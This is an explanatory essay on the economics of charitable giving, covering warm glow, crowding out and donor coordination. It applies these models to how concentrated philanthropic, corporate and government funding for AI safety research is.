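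Population growth, which lowers participation in Andreoni's derivation, cannot explain the fall in participation. The American population grew by less than a fifth between 2000 and 2020. In the earlier example with evenly spread wealth, that much growth would reduce the contributing share by about 8%, but participation in the panel fell by about 30%. The share the model predicts for a country this size was also already close to zero in 2000.

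### Giving for its own sake

Andreoni addressed this in papers from 1989 and 1990 by adding a warm glow to the model. A person's wellbeing now depends on private consumption x, total provision G and their own gift g. The gift counts twice, once as part of G and once as a source of warm glow. Andreoni called this mixture of motives impure altruism.

In the pure model, a person stops giving once others provide enough. With a warm glow, the first unit given also brings a benefit that others cannot supply. If that benefit is worth more than the private consumption the person gives up, they will give no matter how large G becomes.

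Suppose wellbeing is x × G × (g + 20). When G is very large, the person's gift hardly changes it, so they choose g to make (w − g) × (g + 20) as large as possible. The best gift is

g = (w − 20)/2

Anyone with more than 20 gives half of the excess, and anyone with less gives nothing. There is still a corner solution, but the cutoff no longer rises towards the top of the wealth distribution as the population grows. In a population of a million with wealth spread evenly from 0 to 100, 80% of people give a total of about 16 million. In the pure model with half-and-half tastes, 0.14% of the same population give a total of 99.9.

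This version also accounts for people who stop giving because they can no longer afford it. Someone whose wealth falls from 25 to 15 drops below the cutoff and stops giving, regardless of how much others give.

### Transfers between donors who enjoy giving

Warm glow breaks the neutrality result even when everyone contributes. Let α be the share of an extra unit of wealth that a contributor would add to their gift if total provision, G, stayed the same. In the pure model α is always 1, since contributors give away all their wealth above a cutoff that depends only on G. With a warm glow, α is normally below 1, because contributors want to spend part of any extra wealth on themselves.

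Adding up everyone's responses, as Ribar and Wilhelm do, leads to a simple rule for small changes in wealth:

change in G = c × sum of (α × change in wealth)

The sum runs over all contributors, and c is positive and the same for every transfer. Moving money from one contributor to another raises G only if the recipient has the higher α, which Andreoni interpreted as greater altruism.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have wealth of 60. Ann is a pure altruist who weights private consumption and the public good equally, so her α is 1. Ben cares only about his private consumption and his own gift, and always gives half his wealth, so his α is a half.

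| Wealth of Ann and Ben | Ann's gift | Ben's gift | Total provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 70 and 50 | 22.5 | 25 | 47.5 |
| 50 and 70 | 7.5 | 35 | 42.5 |

Moving 10 from Ben to Ann raises total provision by 2.5, and moving 10 the other way lowers it by the same amount. A person is "more altruistic" here if their giving responds more to the need for the public good. Ann is more altruistic in this sense, even though Ben gives twice as much as she does when they are equally wealthy.

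For the same reason, crowding out depends on who pays the tax. If the government takes 10 from Ann and spends it on the public good, she cuts her gift by 10 and the total stays at 45. If it takes the 10 from Ben instead, he cuts his gift by only 5, Ann cuts hers by 2.5, and the total rises to 47.5.

### Why warm glow dominates when there are many donors

Warm glow outweighs concern for the total quite quickly as the number of donors rises. Suppose n people have 60 each and wellbeing is x × G × g, where x is a person's own consumption, G is total provision and g is their own gift. Giving one more unit raises the donor's own gift by a proportion 1/g, but raises total provision by a proportion of only 1/G. Since everyone gives the same amount, G is n times g, so warm glow is n times as strong a reason to give the last unit as the increase in the public good.

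A lone donor with these tastes gives 40. With ten donors, each gives 31.4, and with a hundred, each gives 30.1, barely more than the 30 they would give for the warm glow alone. A lone donor offsets 17% of a small outside grant, ten donors together offset about 4%, and a hundred offset about 0.5%.

Ribar and Wilhelm make a similar calculation for donors with much weaker warm glow, who put nine times as much weight on the public good as on warm glow. In their example, the government taxes the donors to pay for its spending. By giving less, donors then offset 70% of the spending when there is one donor, 37% with ten, 15% with fifty and 9% with a hundred. So when enough others give, even people who care mostly about results can behave as if they cared only about giving.

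Some kinds of warm glow do not have this effect. In another of Ribar and Wilhelm's examples, a donor's own gift and the total are perfect substitutes. A large enough total therefore satisfies the wish to give, and crowding out is complete in the limit.

The theory thus offers a test for charities with many donors. If people still give the last dollar they give because they care about the total, government grants should displace almost all private gifts. If grants displace very little, people must give that last dollar for some benefit of giving itself.

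### What government grants do to private gifts

Ribar and Wilhelm ran this test on 125 American charities that worked in international relief and development between 1986 and 1992. They chose this field because the donors were unlikely to use the services themselves. Someone who gives to a local hospital, by contrast, may be thinking of their own future treatment. They excluded charities, such as the American Red Cross, that spent more than a quarter of their programme budget in the United States.

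The average charity received $13.2 million a year in private contributions and $9.7 million in government support. The regressions compared how the two changed over time. The main difficulty was that a famine or war can increase both at once, which would hide any crowding out. Ribar and Wilhelm therefore controlled for the year, the charity, its leadership, and yearly changes affecting each type of work and each region.

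With the fullest set of controls, an extra dollar of government money reduced private gifts by 13 cents, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a reduction of more than 23 cents. With fewer controls, the estimates ranged from 2 to 9 cents, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. An extra dollar spent by other charities doing similar work reduced gifts by 5 cents, and by at most 8. All these reductions are far smaller than the dollar-for-dollar reduction that the pure model predicts when donors pay the tax.

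The estimates could still be too low. The controls do not capture every crisis or burst of publicity, and Ribar and Wilhelm could not find a source of variation in government funding that was clearly unrelated to private giving. When they used the previous year's grants instead of the current year's, the estimated crowding out disappeared.

Donors may also know little about government grants. Ribar and Wilhelm calculate that this lack of knowledge could make complete crowding out look like no crowding out, but only if donors were extremely uncertain. In their example, a donor expecting a grant of $100 would need to have a standard deviation of $369 around that estimate.

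Another possible channel is fundraising. The charities raised more than $8 over two years for each dollar they spent on it, so a charity that cut its fundraising by 5 cents after receiving a dollar of government money could lose about 40 cents in gifts. Donors would have given less because nobody asked them, even though their tastes and plans had not changed. Ribar and Wilhelm report, however, that leaving fundraising out of the regressions did not alter their conclusions.

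Other field studies also found little crowding out. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni 1993) lists estimates of 28% by Burton Abrams and Mark Schmitz, 5% by Charles Clotfelter, and 13% by Bruce Kingma, who studied gifts to public radio. These estimates all concern modest changes in public funding. But when American governments greatly expanded poor relief in the 1930s, private welfare contributions fell sharply. Ribar and Wilhelm suggest that their theory can accommodate both findings, because concern for total provision should matter more when that total is small.

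### Andreoni's crowding-out experiment

Field studies cannot show whether crowding out is incomplete because of donors' preferences or because of how charities and governments operate. Andreoni's 1993 experiment left out charities and was run with 108 economics students in groups of three. The students knew only that putting tokens into a common fund would benefit the others in their group at their own expense.

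Each participant had seven tokens, and a table showed the payoff for every combination of their own gift and the other two members' gifts. In equilibrium each would give three tokens, but the group would earn the most if each gave six. Participants played 20 rounds and changed groups every four rounds. They never learned who was in their group.

In the tax condition, the payoff table already included two tokens from each person. Participants chose how much to add, so the predicted gift fell from 3 to 1 and the predicted total stayed the same. The experiment included two further conditions to test whether the table's layout affected the results.

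| Condition | Available choices | Average contribution, including any tax |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 to 7 | 2.78 |
| Tax | 0 to 5, added to a tax of 2 | 3.35 |
| Compulsory minimum | 2 to 7 | 3.35 |
| Tax with a larger table | 0 to 7, added to a tax of 2 | 3.50 |

The tax of 2 raised contributions by 0.57, so participants offset 71.5% of it. In the last round before each change of groups, when nobody could influence their partners' later choices, they offset 84%. Both differences between the tax and no-tax conditions were statistically significant.

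Part of the remaining effect comes from the corner. About 16% of choices in the no-tax condition were gifts of 0 or 1, which the tax made impossible. Raising only those gifts to 2 would lift the average from 2.78 to 3.03, almost half of the total increase. Taxed participants also contributed 4 or more in 38.9% of cases, compared with 25.6% without the tax, and the corner cannot explain that difference.

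Crowding out was much greater in the laboratory than in the field. Ribar and Wilhelm's theory predicts this difference, because in the experiment three people's gifts make up the whole public good, so each gift matters. But the laboratory also lacked a cause to believe in, a fundraiser and an audience, and Andreoni thought the absence of such influences might explain the gap. The comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gap is due to group size.

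### Social pressure, reciprocity and visibility

A person may also give without enjoying it. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults had donated at a shop's checkout, where saying no can be awkward. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier tested the effect of social pressure in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). They left flyers at some homes announcing when a fundraiser would visit. The flyers reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%, although people who enjoy giving would have had a reason to be home. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%, and most of the lost gifts were below $10.

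Social pressure therefore explains some small gifts particularly well. It also predicts wide participation in a large population, since the discomfort of refusing doesn't depend on how much the charity already has. It is less convincing as an explanation for gifts that nobody asked for.

Robert Sugden proposed a different motive in *Reciprocity* (1984). In his theory, people feel obliged not to free ride on others' efforts. If everyone else in a group gives at least a certain amount, a person should give that amount too, provided they would want everyone in the group to do so. The obligation can arise in any group the person belongs to, so a member of a congregation may feel obliged to give because the other members do, even though half the country gives nothing.

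A central prediction of the pure model is that altruists give less when others give more. A person motivated only by warm glow doesn't change their gift, and a reciprocator may give more. Andreoni's taxed participants behaved partly like reciprocators. They knew that the others would put in at least two tokens each, and they were more willing to contribute four or more. Andreoni thought that warm-glow givers might also do this if a guaranteed minimum made them less afraid that others would exploit their generosity. The economist Vernon Smith suggested to him that participants might feel no warm glow and simply want to cooperate without being made "suckers".

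Some donors want others to know that they gave. Charities often publish donors' names in bands, such as $500 to $999, and a donor who cares about reputation has a reason to give exactly the lowest amount in a band. William Harbaugh reported this clustering in lawyers' gifts to their law school in *The Prestige Motive for Making Charitable Transfers* (1998). Reputation cannot explain the results of Andreoni's experiment, where participants were anonymous to each other, or why people drop cash into a collection box unobserved. But it may matter a great deal for gifts that put a name on a building.

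### Can warm glow be wrong?

Critics object that warm glow can fit any pattern of giving. If a person gives more than the pure model predicts, an economist can always add a taste for giving just strong enough to account for the difference. Warm glow then describes the gap between the model and the data without explaining it.

The objection is fair when the only evidence is that people give, but it has less force when the model predicts how giving changes. If people have fixed preferences over x, G and g, crowding out should shrink as others give more, because an extra unit of total provision then matters less to them. Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie tested this in *Why Do People Give?* (2017), using real gifts to children whose homes had been damaged by fire. They found less crowding out when funding from others was high than when it was low.

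They also found that warm glow was weak in their experiment and that concern for the child explained most of the giving. Each participant was the only one giving to a particular child, so this fits the prediction that results matter more to donors when there are few donors. In their study of relief charities, Ribar and Wilhelm claim only that donors' concern for what their money achieves has little effect on the last dollar given, at the levels of funding they observed. This does not mean that donors in general are indifferent to results.

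In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (2008), Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman tested whether people give when their gifts cannot change how much a charity receives. Participants could give to a charity of their choice, but the experimenters cut their own donation to it by a dollar for each dollar a participant gave. About 57% of participants still gave, and the average gift was about 20% of the money they had been handed.

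This is strong evidence against the pure model, which predicts no giving. It is weaker evidence that people enjoy giving, since some participants may have given because they thought the experimenters expected it, or may not have fully understood the arrangement. "Warm glow" in the formal sense covers any benefit that comes from one's own gift, including relief from guilt and the approval of others. These motives can have the same effect on crowding out but different effects on wellbeing. A fundraiser who gives donors a chance to enjoy giving makes them better off, but one who makes it embarrassing to refuse may make them worse off even when they give.

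### How much of the pure model survives

The prediction that only the richest give does not fit the evidence. Between about half and four-fifths of American households give, depending on the measure, and many have modest incomes. Differences in tastes cannot explain such widespread giving within the pure altruism model, which predicts that only a tiny group in a large population will give, whatever the mix of tastes.

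The prediction about where the money comes from looks much better than the prediction about who gives. It could be roughly right if small donors give out of warm glow, habit or social pressure while the largest donors respond to what a cause needs. Many more households can start giving without adding much to the total. ECFA's *Study Finds Giving Exceeded $600 Billion in 2025* cites an estimate that a new American tax deduction could add about 8 million donor households but only $4.39 billion a year. That is about $550 per household and 0.7% of total giving.

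However, rich people would supply most of the money under almost any theory, so concentration alone is not evidence for the pure model. If everyone gave the same percentage of their wealth, gifts would be as concentrated as wealth. In the warm-glow example with a cutoff of 20, the richest tenth own 19% of the wealth and give 23% of the money donated. A large share of giving by the rich supports the pure model only if big donors also adjust their gifts in response to what others give.

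The same problem arises in explaining the decline in small donors. In the pure model, when the richest people get richer, total provision rises and less wealthy people stop giving. Some former donors reason similarly. *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (2026) reports that 59% of lapsed donors with household incomes above $70,000 agreed that much richer people should give instead. But they may not have stopped giving for that reason, and Ribar and Wilhelm found that donors barely reacted to other charities' spending. Financial strain is at least as plausible a cause.

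Not all of the very rich give, either. The NonProfit Times' *Wealthiest Donors’ Philanthropy Rebounding But Prioritized* (2023) reports that 85% of affluent households gave in 2022, with an average gift of $34,917. The 15% who did not give are consistent with a pure model with varied tastes, but the high participation is hard to reconcile with it, because the model predicts that most affluent people will leave the giving to a few.

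Ribar and Wilhelm's regressions used each charity's total private contributions, so they cannot show whether its largest donors reacted differently from the rest. Their theory suggests that donors should respond most to one another, and the pure model should work best, where a few people supply nearly all the money and each can see that their own gift changes the total.

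## Who pays for AI safety research

A few donors supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety research. In 2025, about 70% of the known total came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The three largest funders together supplied about 88%. AI companies also pay their own staff to do safety research. They may spend more on it than all philanthropists combined, but they don't publish comparable figures.

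### What counts as AI safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Most definitions include technical work on the systems, such as making them pursue what people intend (alignment), studying how they work inside (interpretability) and testing what they can do. Broader definitions add computer security, policy work and training and recruiting researchers ("fieldbuilding").

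Funders define AI safety differently. The totals in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, with biosecurity counted separately. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI, has an "AI resilience" programme that combines the safety of AI models with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The model safety part includes independent testing, industry standards and foundational research.

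Estimates also differ because people count funding differently. A funder may report a three-year grant in full in the year it approves it. If a large funder gives to a smaller one that makes its own grants, the same money can be counted twice. One-off gifts can also distort a yearly total. The wiki page *Longtermist Funders* lists a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

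Estimates go out of date quickly too. The same wiki page puts all AI safety funding at $120–150 million a year, including $65 million from Coefficient Giving. But Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 was $168 million, more than the wiki's total for the whole field.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed more than $8 billion across all its causes since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Its commitments to AI safety have roughly doubled or tripled each year.

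| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

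Because these grants cover multiple years, commitments can grow faster than research spending. The Epoch AI grant, for example, is about $23 million a year. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant only the previous November, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

Some of the money comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from outside Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If its AI grants had the same mix of donors, the couple supplied about 80% of the $351 million, or $280 million.

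The forecast for 2026 is hard to reconcile with Berger's forecast for the whole organisation, which TNW reports as $2 billion that year, with about half going to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. That would leave roughly $1 billion for AI safety, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and everything else. Either the total will be higher than he expected, or the two forecasts count multi-year commitments differently.

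Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to AsiaOne.

### Other philanthropic funders

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors on where to give and runs its own funds. It directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. At that pace, it would direct about $350 million in 2026. This money comes from several donors, so Longview's share of funding is not any one person's share.

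Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20–40 million in 2026. Most of its grants aim to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe, but some of them support policy work rather than research, since Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches.

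The Swiss non-profit Macroscopic gave roughly $30 million in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026. Its interests include cooperation between advanced AI systems, the welfare of AI systems and preventing misuse of AI. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, put $10 million into a programme of academic safety research.

Smaller funds make many small grants. Manifund, an online platform where individual grantmakers choose projects, gave about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving's public database lists 226 AI safety grants for the same year, worth about $400 million. The average grant was about $26,000 at Manifund and $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund gives roughly $3 million a year to individuals and new projects, in grants of $5,000 to $200,000.

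A new fund doesn't necessarily bring in new donors. Lightcone Commons, announced in 2026, expects to give about $20 million in its first year. Much of its initial money comes from donors who were already funding the field, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund.

### How concentrated philanthropic funding is

The table combines funders' own figures with rough estimates for the smaller funds. The 2026 column contains forecasts, mostly of money that funders had not yet given when they published their plans.

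| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
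| Total | 505 | 1,543 |

In 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied 70% of this total. Together with Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it supplied 88%. Forecasts for 2026 put Coefficient Giving at 65% and the top three at 94%, because Longview and Macroscopic are growing much faster than the small funds.

The OpenAI Foundation is not in the table because it has not published how much of its resilience programme goes to model safety. If all of the first $130 million counted as model safety funding, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would fall to 60% and the top three's share to 88%.

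Using a broader definition of AI safety funding makes little difference to the 2025 result. Coefficient Giving's share is 72% if we count the $400 million in its public database, which includes grants outside its narrower AI safety total. Counting individual donors instead of Coefficient Giving as a whole makes more difference. If Moskovitz and Tuna supplied 80% of Coefficient Giving's AI money, they accounted for about 56% of philanthropic AI safety funding in 2025.

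All these shares are probably somewhat too high, since the table leaves out private gifts and some smaller foundations. It may also count some money twice. But even if the table omitted $100 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving would still have supplied 58%.

### What AI companies spend

AI companies do much of their safety research in-house. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic explains that it keeps safety and interpretability research inside the business because this work has both a public benefit and commercial value.

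That mixture makes the spending hard to measure. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may reduce the risk of harm, but it also improves the product, so somebody has to decide how much of the cost counts as safety. Computing power raises the same problem, since researchers may run a safety experiment on a model that the company trained for customers. Google DeepMind also has its own safety teams, but its parent company, Alphabet, reports research spending as a single total for many kinds of work.

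In July 2023, OpenAI made a rare measurable promise. Over four years, it would give 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later.

Companies disclose more about their outside gifts, but most of these gifts don't pay for AI safety research. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists several of Anthropic's commitments. The Straits Times describes a cyberdefence programme in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), and EconoTimes describes a much smaller research grant in *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

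| Company | Commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 billion | AI tools, training and technical help for defending essential services against cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | $2 million | Research on how AI affects children |
| Anthropic | $200 million | Studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs |
| Anthropic | $150 million | Placing early-career workers at non-profits to help them use AI |
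| Anthropic | $50 million | Non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards |

The last of these concerns AI safety but pays for political advocacy rather than research. Companies have also funded outside safety research directly, on a smaller scale. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists, including Tallinn, in creating an AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million.

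Nobody can calculate exact funding shares that include in-house research. The next table adds assumed amounts of company spending to the $505 million of philanthropy in 2025 to show how much the shares vary with that assumption.

| Assumed company spending in 2025 | Coefficient Giving's share of all funding |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| $200 million | 50% |
| $500 million | 35% |
| $1 billion | 23% |
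| $2 billion | 14% |

Company spending of only about $200 million would bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half. That would pay for 200 researchers if each cost $1 million a year, including computing power. So although Coefficient Giving dominates funding for independent research, it may supply only a modest part of all the money spent on AI safety. Funding may still be concentrated when company spending is included, since a handful of companies probably account for most of the in-house work.

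### What governments spend

Governments fund both safety research and public bodies that test AI models. In one of the best-known programmes, the UK government put an initial £100 million in 2023 into a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The institute tests companies' models as well as doing and funding research, so its budget is not comparable with a total for research grants.

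In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. Government money covered only part of it, since the backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences as well as public bodies. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was about eight times as large. Irving, who leads Resolution, had been the institute's chief scientist.

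In 2023, the US National Science Foundation launched a $20 million programme on safe machine-learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The European Union supports related work through Horizon Europe, its main research programme, but under the wider heading of trustworthy AI, which also covers subjects such as fairness and privacy.

Berger argues that philanthropy has a natural role in building safeguards because governments move more slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also says the government institutes in the US and UK have had trouble keeping staff, according to TNW. Berger may have an interest in making both points, since he runs the largest philanthropic funder, but the sums in these government programmes do look small beside its recent grants.

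### Money expected from OpenAI and Anthropic

Much larger sums may come from the rising value of AI companies. Nan Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated in May that three sources held about $370 billion for charitable purposes. She is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Her estimate had three parts:

- The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
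- Anthropic's seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Assuming that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, this came to about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees had set aside shares for charity, which the company partly matched. Ransohoff put these at about $60 billion.

Newer figures give a similar total but a different mix. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, shortly after announcing a Public Benefit Fund. The OpenAI foundation's figure comes from a tax filing, as reported by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Anthropic figures come from Canelakes, adjusted to the $83 share price where necessary.

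| Source | Estimated value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The foundation already holds the shares and share rights |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares to a company it owns, with no timetable for giving them away |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $20 billion | Most employees cannot yet sell or give away the bulk of their shares |
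| Anthropic's matching of those pledges | $46 billion | Anthropic pays the match in shares |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable |

These add up to about $415 billion, but the total depends heavily on share prices. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the founders' pledges were worth nearly $80 billion in late October. At the November share price, they were worth $112 billion.

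None of the $415 billion is reserved for AI safety research. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, of which $40.5 million went to 208 American community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. But those grants cover all its causes, including medical research and jobs.

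OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's resilience programme. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants across its four areas. The foundation also plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and curing diseases "in the years ahead", but it doesn't give a date or say what share will go to model safety.

Anthropic's new fund may add little to safety research. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), the company intends to continue that work in-house and use the fund for other giving. It suggests large donations to traditional non-profits or direct payments to groups such as workers affected by AI. The founders have not decided who will receive their money. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme, but their choices may vary widely.

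The timing is also uncertain. Restrictions on selling shares last up to 180 days after the November sale for employees and up to a year for founders. Many employees' shares may then go into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax benefit and let them recommend grants later. These funds have no minimum yearly payout.

Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich disagreed about how much this matters in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion. Reich worried that money would sit in these accounts for years, and noted that even the rich tended to give only about 1% or 1.5% a year in earlier waves of new wealth. Berger replied that donor-advised funds pay out about 20% a year on average. He thought Ransohoff's assumption of 10% a year was reasonable, though very uncertain. Reich thought donors who expect AI to transform the world soon might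 spend faster than earlier philanthropists.

If donors paid out 1% to 10% of the $415 billion each year, they would give about $4 billion to $42 billion. Coefficient Giving put about a third of its 2025 giving into AI safety. If the new donors did the same, the field would receive $1.4 billion to $14 billion a year from them. If they put in only 5% of their giving, it would receive $0.2 billion to $2.1 billion a year, compared with the $1.5 billion that existing philanthropic funders expected to provide in 2026.

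## How well the model fits AI safety funding

A few donors supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety research, as the pure model predicts. Almost any theory of giving predicts this, so a better way to test the model is to look at which rich people give and how they respond to one another's gifts.

### Which rich people give

If everyone had the same tastes, the world's richest people would fund AI safety, but most of them give it little or nothing. Moskovitz and Tuna, who supplied an estimated 56% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025, have far less money than Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Musk spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion foundation, and that most of its 2025 giving went to another Musk non-profit. Bezos had just donated $198.9 million of Amazon stock over two days for schools and environmental work.

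Philanthropists fund other public goods on a large scale. They gave roughly $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

Wealth alone is therefore a poor guide to who funds AI safety. The version of the model with differing tastes does better because it ranks people by dropout value, the amount that others must provide before a person stops giving. Suppose someone can spend $10 billion a year and would put 4% of their full income into AI safety. Their dropout value is 10 × 0.04/0.96, or about $417 million. Philanthropists provided about $505 million in 2025, so this person gives nothing, even though they would pay for research if nobody else did.

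### Testing the version with differing tastes

Nobody can observe a dropout value directly. If an economist infers it from the fact that a person gives, the model only redescribes the pattern of giving. To test the model, the economist has to estimate tastes from one set of facts and use them to predict another.

The model can be roughly fitted to Moskovitz and Tuna's giving. They gave about $800 million to all causes in 2025, including about $280 million to AI safety, while other philanthropists gave AI safety about $225 million. If the $800 million is treated as the couple's budget and their giving to other causes as private consumption, their full income (their budget plus others' giving to AI safety) was $1,025 million. Total AI safety funding was $505 million, so their taste for AI safety was about 49% of full income. With that taste, they would stop giving to AI safety once others gave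 about $780 million a year.

In 2026, other funders expect to provide about $540 million. The table shows what the couple would give if their taste stayed the same.

| Couple's budget for all causes in 2026 | Predicted gift to AI safety |
|---|---|
| $800 million, as in 2025 | $120 million |
| $1.2 billion | $320 million |
| $2 billion | $710 million |
| $2.6 billion | $1 billion |

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving expects about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The model fits if their budget has roughly tripled. That is possible, since Coefficient Giving has also committed $1 billion to global health charities this year. But Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' assets grew by only about half between the end of 2023 and December 2025. Much of the increase in giving therefore seems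 to come from a decision to spend sooner, which the model can't capture because it covers only one period.

The calculation also depends on what counts as the public good. If AI companies spent $1 billion on safety research in 2025, and the couple considered it as useful as the work they fund, a taste of 74% would fit their giving as well as 49% does when company spending is left out. Two years of gifts from one donor are too little data to tell which is right.

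A stronger test would measure tastes separately, for example by asking wealthy people how much they worry about AI before they start giving. It would also need to rule out the simpler explanation that the main funders heard about the problem earlier than other rich people because they made their fortunes at companies such as Facebook, Skype and Google. If others don't give because they don't know about the problem, publicity could bring in new donors even while total funding rises, whereas the model predicts that rising funding will push donors out if everyone already knows about the cause.

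### The giver's dilemma

Large donors have openly discussed whether to give less when others give. The best-known discussion concerns GiveWell, which researches global health charities and advised Good Ventures on its grants to them.

In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she does best by supporting something else instead. Bob has the same incentive, so each hides their plans and waits for the other to give first. GiveWell's preferred solution was for both to be honest about their plans and each pay half.

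The standard model predicts exactly who pays, but it cannot do so here. Alice and Bob both want the charity to receive a fixed amount, however rich they are, so the public good is not a normal good. Any split of donations that reaches that amount is a Nash equilibrium, and who pays depends on who commits first or bargains harder.

In a real case that year, a donor told GiveWell about a planned gift of $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought the charity could use $6.3 million, while the donor favoured up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken the gift into account, it would have recommended $1 million less from others, and the charity would still have received $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the year, the charity would have received $7.3 million. They agreed on $6.8 million, so the $1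 million gift raised the total by $500,000.

GiveWell also persuaded Good Ventures to announce its grants before December, when most individuals give. Otherwise Good Ventures could have waited and filled whatever gaps remained, and an individual's choice of charity would have made no difference.

GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies for a large donor. The table shows what happens when individuals give a charity one more dollar, if its funding gap is large enough.

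| Policy | Good Ventures' response | Change in the charity's total |
|---|---|---|
| "Funging" (filling whatever gap remains) | Gives $1 less | None |
| Matching | Gives $1 more | $2 |
| Splitting (paying a fixed share of the gap) | Gives the same | $1 |

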